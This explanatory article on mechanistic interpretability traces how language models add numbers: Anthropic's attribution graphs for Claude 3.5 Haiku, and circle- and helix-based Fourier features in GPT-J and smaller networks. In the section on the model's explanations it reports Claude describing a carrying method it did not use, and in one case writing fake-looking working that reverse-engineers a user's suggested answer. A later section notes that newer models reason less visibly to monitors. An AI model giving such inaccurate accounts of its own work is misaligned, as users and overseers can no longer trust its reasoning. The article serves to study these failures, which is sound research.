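# Non-human algorithms inside language models that produce human-like outputs

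## What does it mean to reach the same answer by a different process?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers design a general architecture with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic training procedure tunes those numbers until the program predicts text well. The trained model can answer questions, translate and do sums, often with the same result an educated person would give. Nobody chose the methods it uses, so researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability look for them inside the trained model. Some of the procedures they have found are not taught in any school. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced one in which models add two numbers by rotating positions on circles.

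Cases like this revive the question of whether two systems that give the same answers must work in the same way, which philosophers and psychologists debated long before language models existed. Cognitive science has a vocabulary for discussing this question, but applying it to language models requires some understanding of what happens between a model's input and its output.

### From tokens to a prediction

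Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which dates from 2017. These models first split text into tokens, which are often words, parts of words or short numbers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show how a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The splits need not follow grammar or separate a number into its digits. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives 365 as one unit, with no separate digits to line up in columns.

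An embedding step then swaps each identifier for a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that training has shaped to reflect what the token can mean. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer adds two things to it. For token position *i* and layer *l*:

*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *m*(*i*, *l*)

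Here *h* is the residual stream, *a* is the output of attention and *m* is the output of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions by computing what to add at position *i* from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and attention can remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at that position, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result. Roughly, a neuron is a rule of the form "to the extent that this pattern is present, add that one".

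After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The whole computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts another pass. So when the answer to a sum is a single token, all the arithmetic has to happen in one pass through a fixed stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied). Newer "reasoning" models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes input to later passes, but every token still comes from a single forward pass.

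Training mostly consists of predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. In the prediction stage, the score depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct token, so any internal procedure that predicts well scores well, whether or not a person would think of it.

### How researchers look inside

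Researchers can record every number a model computes while it processes an input. These numbers, called activations, form a far more complete record than any neuroscientist has of a brain, but they are hard to interpret. Much of the work looks for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something identifiable, such as "the sum ends in 5". Many features behave like directions in the space of possible activation vectors, though some have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, cite earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Other work looks for circuits, which are sets of model parts that together carry out one task. An early example was a small group of attention components that GPT-2 uses to fill in the indirect object of a sentence.

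A probe is a small separate program that learns to detect some property of a text from the model's activations. A researcher might run a model on thousands of sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to tell past tense from present. If the probe succeeds, information about tense is available at that layer, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a "clean" sum, *a* + *b*, and saved one of its activations. They then ran it on a "corrupted" sum with a different first number, pasted the saved activation in at the same place, and measured how far the score of the original answer rose, averaged over 100 pairs of sums. A large rise means the pasted activation carries something the answer depends on. This is causal evidence, and much stronger than a successful probe.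 Steering is a blunter intervention, in which a researcher adds the pattern for some feature to the activations during an ordinary run and observes how the output changes. This shows that the pattern can push the output in a given direction, but a strong push may take the model into a state it never enters on its own, so steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

### Problem, algorithm and hardware

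The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr illustrated his levels of analysis with a cash register. Shoppers expect that the order of the goods will not affect the bill, that paying for two piles separately will cost the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item will cancel its price. These expectations are enough to identify addition as the right operation, which is the computational level of description. At the algorithmic level, the register may use Arabic numerals and carry from right to left. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm on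 very different hardware. Different algorithms can also perform addition, because the most convenient steps depend on how numbers are represented, such as carrying for digits in columns or rotation for positions on a circle.

An earlier memo by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels and described them as nearly independent. For example, someone can know that a system adds correctly without knowing how it adds.

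Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand a language model's chips, matrix multiplications and training objective very well, but still cannot predict much of what the model does. The matrix multiplications are a kind of algorithm, but they follow the same scheme whether the model is adding or rhyming, so they cannot explain how it adds as opposed to how it rhymes. Engineers lack an intermediate description of what the activations represent and how the model combines them.

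### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1998), in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's inputs and outputs, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the algorithm that produces them. A textbook chapter, *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, also requires, for strong equivalence, that both systems build the algorithm from the same basic operations. A transformer and a brain would almost certainly fail that condition, so the looser version, which requires only the same outputs and the same algorithm, is more useful for comparing models with people.

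Even the looser version doesn't settle how closely two procedures must match to count as the same. Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture*, wanted to compare them down to operations that contain no further intermediate representations, but conceded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions identifies those operations. Two systems might both work out the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer, and so match at that level of detail, but carry out each of those steps differently. A claim that a model adds "like a person" or "unlike a person" is therefore incomplete without a stated level of detail.

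Outputs alone cannot establish strong equivalence, but the side effects of a process can count for or against it. Psychologists look at which problems take longer, which errors occur, and what intermediate results turn up along the way. Pylyshyn describes a well-known experiment by Saul Sternberg, who asked people to memorize a few letters and then to say, as fast as possible, whether a new letter was among them. Response times rose steadily with the length of the list, and they rose just as steeply when the letter was on the list as when it was not. A search that stopped on finding its target would have produced a slope only half as steep for letters on the list. People apparently check the whole list every time, although to them it feels as if no search takes place at all. (Pylyshyn notes that some disagreement about the result persists.)

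Errors can be just as revealing in a language model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, so a test using only lists of 30 letters would have shown nothing odd. Someone counting one letter at a time has no reason to find 29 so much harder. The likely explanation is that "30" appears more often in written text, and a system trained to predict text leans towards common answers.

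Shared errors are harder to interpret. Ku and colleagues also report that GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in patterns that resemble human ones. That could reflect a similar process, or just the human writing the model learned from. More generally, *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence such as response times and verbal reports cannot decide between rival computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. If that is right, psychologists need to look at brains to settle the question. The problem is less severe for language models, because researchers can intervene on their internal states directly.

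### Block's machine

A program can produce human-like output by a very simple process. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and filling in stock replies. If someone mentioned their father, for instance, it replied with a ready-made question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, so someone who wanted to judge intelligence by behavior alone could ask for a longer and harder test.

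In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block supposes that programmers list every one of these in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say, and store the list in a very simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges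 that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a speaker chooses from 10,000 words and says 1,000 of them in an hour, there are 10^4000 possible sequences, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This does not weaken Block's argument, which targets a behavioral definition of intelligence, because one counterexample that is possible in principle is enough to refute a definition. But it makes the machine a poor comparison for a language model. Even a few trillion parameters cannot hold such a table, so a model that copes with arbitrary conversation must be doing something more general than looking up whole replies.

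Block also allows that a system can be intelligent without working the way people do. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose psychology rests on quite different mechanisms, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He disqualifies the lookup machine because its processing lacks "richness", which he admits he cannot define. On his account, finding that a model adds in an unfamiliar way would not by itself count against its intelligence, because that would depend on what the method was.

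Block was writing about intelligence, and applying his point to motives is a further step. That step is the main reason the subject matters outside arithmetic. People infer one another's motives largely from conduct, and they can do this fairly well because their minds work in mostly the same way. A model trained on human text produces sentences that would be good evidence of kindness, caution or resentment if they came from a person. If outputs do not determine the process, the same sentences might come from a system that pursues and avoids things much as people do, or from one that has little in common with people beyond the words. The two systems could behave alike in every situation anyone has tested and differently in a new one. Whether odd methods of addition are any evidence of odd values is a separate question with no obvious answer.

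### What "non-human" can mean

A method can be non-human in the sense that it differs from the textbook method, from what people say they do, or from what measurements show human brains do. Discussions of language models often conflate these comparisons, although they require different evidence.

A departure from the textbook method is the easiest kind of difference to establish and means the least. Pylyshyn points out that ordinary computers do arithmetic quite differently from the way children learn it, using binary numbers and special operations, and nobody finds this disturbing. People also depart from the textbook, for example when they add 99 and 47 by adding 100 and 47 and subtracting 1 instead of using the column method, so such a departure doesn't make a process non-human.

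People's own reports are a better guide to what they do, but an unreliable one. Psychologists have long asked volunteers to think aloud while solving problems, which can produce useful evidence of intermediate steps when the task is slow and deliberate. But Pylyshyn warned that volunteers leave steps out and may rationalize afterwards. Sternberg's volunteers had no sense of searching through a list, though he concluded that they checked every item on it. If he was right, a model that checked every item in a similar task would be using a method very like theirs, even though they would not have described it that way.

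Only the comparison with measured human processing bears directly on strong equivalence. It is also the most demanding comparison, because it requires response times, errors or brain recordings from people doing the same task, in as much detail as the account of the model. Even then, a failure to find the model's method in a brain might only mean that the instruments were too coarse. Adding by rotation on circles is plainly neither the textbook method nor how people describe adding, but studying the model alone cannot show whether it differs from what brains do.

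## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published two companion papers that trace how it adds 36 and 59, giving one of the most detailed accounts of how a language model does arithmetic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and uses addition as a worked example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the same addition mechanism in other kinds of text and also studies tasks such as planning a rhyme and recalling a fact in two steps.

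Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum, works out the last digit separately, and gives the number that fits both. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports no sign that the model adds column by column.

### A readable stand-in for the model

These steps are hard to find by looking at the model's MLP neurons, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many of them. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs and studied that network instead.

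This second network, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of artificial neurons called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training penalized the network for differing from the real MLPs and for having many features active at once, which keeps the result readable. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token.

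Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a "replacement model" that imperfectly copies the original. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as uninterpretable "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

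An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected copy at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can see how much each earlier feature contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes about nine nodes in ten, at the cost of about a fifth of the behavior the graph explains, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

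The team usually labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which leaves a lot to judgment. Arithmetic allows a more exact method. The team ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: *a*+*b*=" with *a* and *b* between 0 and 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They drew an "operand plot" for each feature, a square with *a* along one side and *b* along the other. A feature that responds whenever *b* is near 60 forms a band parallel to one side. A feature that responds to sums near 92 forms a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature that responds only when *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9 forms a regular grid of dots. The plot completely describes a feature's responses within two-digit addition.

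### Rough size and last digit

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", early features represent each number's exact value, last digit and approximate size. The graph then splits into parallel paths.

The path that estimates the size of the sum begins with features for "add something near 57". These feed into a feature for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds into "the sum is near 92". Both the features and their labels are approximate. A similar, somewhat more precise path runs in parallel.

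The path for the last digit does not depend on how large the numbers are. A feature for "add something ending in 9" feeds into one for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the middle one a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that many people have memorized.

The paths meet in features for "the sum ends in 95", and the model outputs 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. In general, if the last digit is right, an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the answer. The model can also do without carrying, because in the graph the tens digit depends on an estimate of the whole sum, which already includes what the 6 and the 9 contribute. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 will get 85. Almost no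 feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

The lookup features may seem a roundabout way to find a last digit, but Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs some step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature received a contribution *p*(*a*) from the first number and *q*(*b*) from the second, and had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

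[*p*(1) + *q*(4)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(3)] = [*p*(1) + *q*(3)] + [*p*(2) + *q*(4)]

If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two separate numbers and a general property of their sum, and features for particular pairs provide it. Those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, for instance, both feed into "say a number ending in 5". So at least part of what looks odd about the method follows from how the network's units combine their inputs.

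### Testing the paths in the real model

An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers also intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal activity and observed the effects on later features and the answer.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the rest of the last-digit path became inactive, while the size path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But suppressing "ends in 9" didn't fit this pattern, since 6 + 6 would give 92 and the model answered 91. They advise taking this sort of numerology "with a grain of salt".

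Suppressing the approximate-size features of the two numbers disrupted the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which is roughly what one would expect if the model still had an estimate of the sum but had lost its last digit.

These results are the best evidence that the two paths exist in the model and are largely separate. They show less about how the paths combine, as the unexplained 91 suggests. The features also don't settle how the model represents the numbers. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the rotation on circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, though some features do not fit that description.

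### Journal volumes and unfinished sums

Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 + 9 active in a wide variety of texts, many without a plus sign, which suggests that it isn't just a trick the model picked up for prompts like "36+59=". One of these texts was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The current measurement had started at minute 6 of the hour, so the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45.

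The 6 + 9 feature was also often active in academic citations. In one, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers recognized from plain sums, along with others for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the 9 + 9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to work out the last digit.

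The citation result is stronger evidence of a general method than any number of correct sums, because it shows the same part of the model doing the same job in text that looks nothing like arithmetic. The graphs do not show how the model recognizes that a citation requires addition, or how it finds the two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27 without writing down the 9. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9", which would be right if the expression ended there. Other features represent the type of expression, and when they indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the features for 4 + 5 also activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

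### The explanation the model gives

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in ordinary conversation. It answered 95, and the graph for that answer contained the same kinds of features as before. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9.

That is the method schools teach, but only part of it matches the graph. The model does add the 6 and the 9 to get a last digit of 5, but the graph shows no step that carries a 1 to the tens column or adds 3, 5 and 1. Because the graphs are incomplete, a missing step is weaker evidence than a visible one. The interventions also suggest that there is no carry, since suppressing the last-digit path should have disrupted the estimate of the sum's size if that estimate depended on one, and it mostly did not.

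Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learns to do sums through automatic adjustments that make the right answer more probable. These processes are separate, and nothing forces their results to match. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by, for example, training a model on different explanations. People also misreport how they did a sum, so the mismatch alone does not make the model unlike them.

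In another of their examples, the mismatch could do more harm. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out what looked like ordinary working and put the cosine at 0.8. According to the graph, it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is somewhat artificial, but a reader who trusted the written working would have believed that the model had calculated the cosine.

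### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes, selected partly by what their tools can detect, and call them existence proofs. The addition study therefore shows that one model sometimes adds this way, but not how often models use methods like this. A newer model may well add differently.

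Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention fixed, so it can trace what information moved between tokens but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed a feature that marked option B as correct but did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the answer. The method is better suited to addition because most of the interesting computation happens after information about both numbers has reached the equals sign.

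The stand-in can also mislead. An intervention has similar effects on the stand-in and the real model one layer later, but the discrepancies grow over further layers. Researchers can also mislabel features. Before they had the operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues thought the 6 + 9 lookup feature was a general "sum ends in 5" feature. They ask how much worse such mistakes must be for features related to refusing requests, where no plot can settle what a feature represents.

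*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises broader doubts. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. The swap from 1995 to 1998 meets that standard fairly well because it predicted a particular wrong answer. The change from 95 to 98 is less convincing because the companion test did not give the predicted answer.

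Goodfire, an interpretability company, had mixed results when it tried to repeat the method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It used GPT-2 Small, an older open model, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be larger than 11. Earlier work had found neurons that make later years more likely and earlier ones less likely, depending on the starting year. Goodfire also found features that make large numbers more likely, but some of the most influential ones depended little on the starting year and could make 62 more likely even when that year ended in 90. The stand-in had relevant features, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons.

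Some researchers now think the stand-in is unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in current models are understandable as they are. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by his colleagues at Goodfire, reports that neurons are active only sparsely and that short descriptions can predict their behavior. If this holds up, researchers could look for the two addition paths in a model's own neurons, without having to ask whether the stand-in introduced them.

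### From complete accounts to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), its main focus had been a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In the year before the update, the team moved towards work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that move as an attempt to work directly on problems that matter for safety.

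Neither change weakens the addition findings, which rest on their own experiments. But the addition graph only partly explains one of the simplest things a model does, and the teams best placed to complete it now have other priorities. Lindsey gives several reasons for the shift, including the need to investigate cases in which models have misbehaved. Another is that developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

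## How can a model add numbers with circles?

The features Anthropic's team found in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't show how a model's activations encode a number. Researchers have found that in several smaller models with public parameters, numbers lie on circles in activation space. A model can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles. With several circles, some coarse and some fine, it can compute the rough size of a sum and its last digit separately, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

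### Numbers as positions on circles

Imagine a clock face with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9 and spaced 36 degrees apart. To place the number 36 on it, start at 0 and count 36 marks. That takes three full turns and six more marks, and ends at 216 degrees, the position of 6. The numbers 6, 16 and 26 end there too, so the position gives the last digit and nothing else. The number of marks in a full turn is the circle's period. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* has the angle

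θ(*n*) = 360° × *n* / *T*

A network can store this angle as two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. As *n* grows, each coordinate follows a wave that repeats every *T* steps. Researchers call the pair a Fourier feature because Fourier analysis describes quantities as sums of such waves.

Several circles together can identify a number that one small circle cannot. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the number 17 sits at 1 on the circle with period 2, at 2 on the period-5 circle, at 7 on the period-10 circle and at 17 on the period-100 circle. The period-2 circle has two positions, one for even numbers and one directly opposite for odd numbers.

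### The Clock algorithm

A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 is 13, which is one full turn of the clock plus one hour. When numbers are spaced evenly around any circle, the angle of *a* + *b* is the angle of *a* plus the angle of *b*, minus any full turns. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method of addition the Clock algorithm.

A network that stores coordinates cannot get this result by adding the coordinates. It needs two identities from school trigonometry, which hold for any angles α and β:

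cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Take 36 + 59 on the period-10 circle. The number 36, at 216 degrees, has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59), and 59, at 324 degrees, has (0.81, −0.59). The identities give

cos(α + β) = (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

sin(α + β) = (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

The point (−1, 0) lies at 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding the angles directly confirms this, since 216 + 324 = 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees. The other circles work in the same way:

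| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is at or near 95 |

To choose an answer, the algorithm scores every candidate on each circle. The score is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's position and the sum's position, so it is 1 when the positions match and −1 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. The algorithm then adds up each candidate's scores from all the circles and picks the candidate with the highest total.

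In principle, the period-100 circle could identify 95 by itself. Like Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of the sum, it needs no separate carrying step. But neighboring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so 94 scores 0.998 and 95 scores 1, a difference that a little noise would hide. The two are easier to separate on the small circles, where 94 scores 0.81 for period 10, 0.31 for period 5 and −1 for period 2. If all four circles have equal weight, 95 totals 4 and 94 totals 1.12.

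The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 85 and 105, which match 95 on every small circle and total 3.81 each. They lie 36 degrees from 95 on the large circle, so the model's angle on that circle can be off by almost 18 degrees, or 5 units, without changing the answer. A model that adds this way should be off by exactly 10 more often than by 1.

A perfectly precise period-10 circle would already give all the information in the period-2 and period-5 circles. Goodfire considers it something of an open question why models have them all, but suspects that the extra circles make up for the imprecision of the larger ones.

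### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

Researchers first found this method in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

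Nanda and colleagues found five circles in the trained network, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. On one circle, the spacing was about 45 degrees. The attention and MLP layers computed the products in the two identities, and a sum of cosines like the one above accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the five circles' frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

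These findings also showed that grokking was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorized its training pairs and then gradually built the circles. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only later, as a penalty on large parameters removed the memorized answers.

Zhong and colleagues then found that a very similar network can use its circles differently. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned the Clock. The other kind had constant attention, which cannot multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, and it learned a method they call the Pizza algorithm.

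The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. For 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle, the midpoint lies in the direction of 270 degrees, half of 540. Doubling that angle gives 540 degrees again, which is the position of 5. Doubling 90 degrees gives the same position, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza.

This method avoids multiplying the two inputs, but it fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a circle with ten marks, the midpoint of 1 and 6 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 7, even though the sums differ. The constant-attention network was less confident about pairs that were nearly opposite, as expected if it used the Pizza algorithm rather than the Clock. The network used several circles to get around this, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. With only one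 circle left in place, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Some researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the neurons that contribute to one representation and compared the groups across hundreds of circuits. They argue that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention carry out the same algorithm on equivalent shapes. Whether they are right depends partly on how detailed the comparison is.

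### Circles learned from text

Circles are a natural choice for sums that wrap around. Models trained on ordinary text have Fourier features too, even though ordinary addition does not wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then got 99.7% of unseen sums right. The researchers also converted the residual stream into predictions partway through the model. Between layers 20 and 30, its predictions were often within 10 of the answer but seldom exactly right.

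When they then removed the long-period waves from the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Removing the short-period waves from the attention outputs lowered accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6. These results are what we would expect if the coarse circles set the answer's approximate size and the fine circles set its last digit.

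The model seems to have learned the circles during its earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on sums alone, it reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no Fourier features and was often off by 1. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained on sums alone reached only 54%. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers gave it token embeddings from a model already trained on text and kept them fixed.

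The periods probably reflect the way people write numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on six-digit sums written in different bases. A probe could read off a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 or 15 in base 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. The researchers explain that a network can split each problem into smaller, independent ones when the base is 10 (2 × 5) or 15 (3 × 5), but not when it is 16.

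### A helix for every number

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in language models that had received no extra training on sums. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, because its MLPs have a simpler design.

In the residual stream after GPT-J's first layer, they found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order on a straight line. A point that goes around a circle while it moves along a line traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers therefore described the activation for a number *a* by the formula

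*h*(*a*) = *C* *B*(*a*)ᵀ

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*₄), sin(2π*a*/*T*₄)]

with the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle. *C* is a matrix, estimated from the model's activations, that sets the direction of the line and the orientation and size of each circle. The formula replaces an activation of 4,096 numbers with nine.

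The researchers used some judgment in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The period-2 wave disappeared from their initial analysis when they used 361 numbers instead of 360. The case for the helix therefore depends on whether it affects the model's answers.

To test this, they used activation patching, but pasted in the helix's approximation of the saved activation instead of the activation itself. If the helix left out something the model uses, the score of the original answer would rise less. They compared the helix with the full activation and with three other approximations: the nine directions in which the activations vary most, the circles without the line, and a polynomial. The table shows how far each approximation raised GPT-J's score for the right answer at its best layer, as a percentage of the rise from the full activation.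 A figure above 100 means the approximation raised the score more than the full activation did.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
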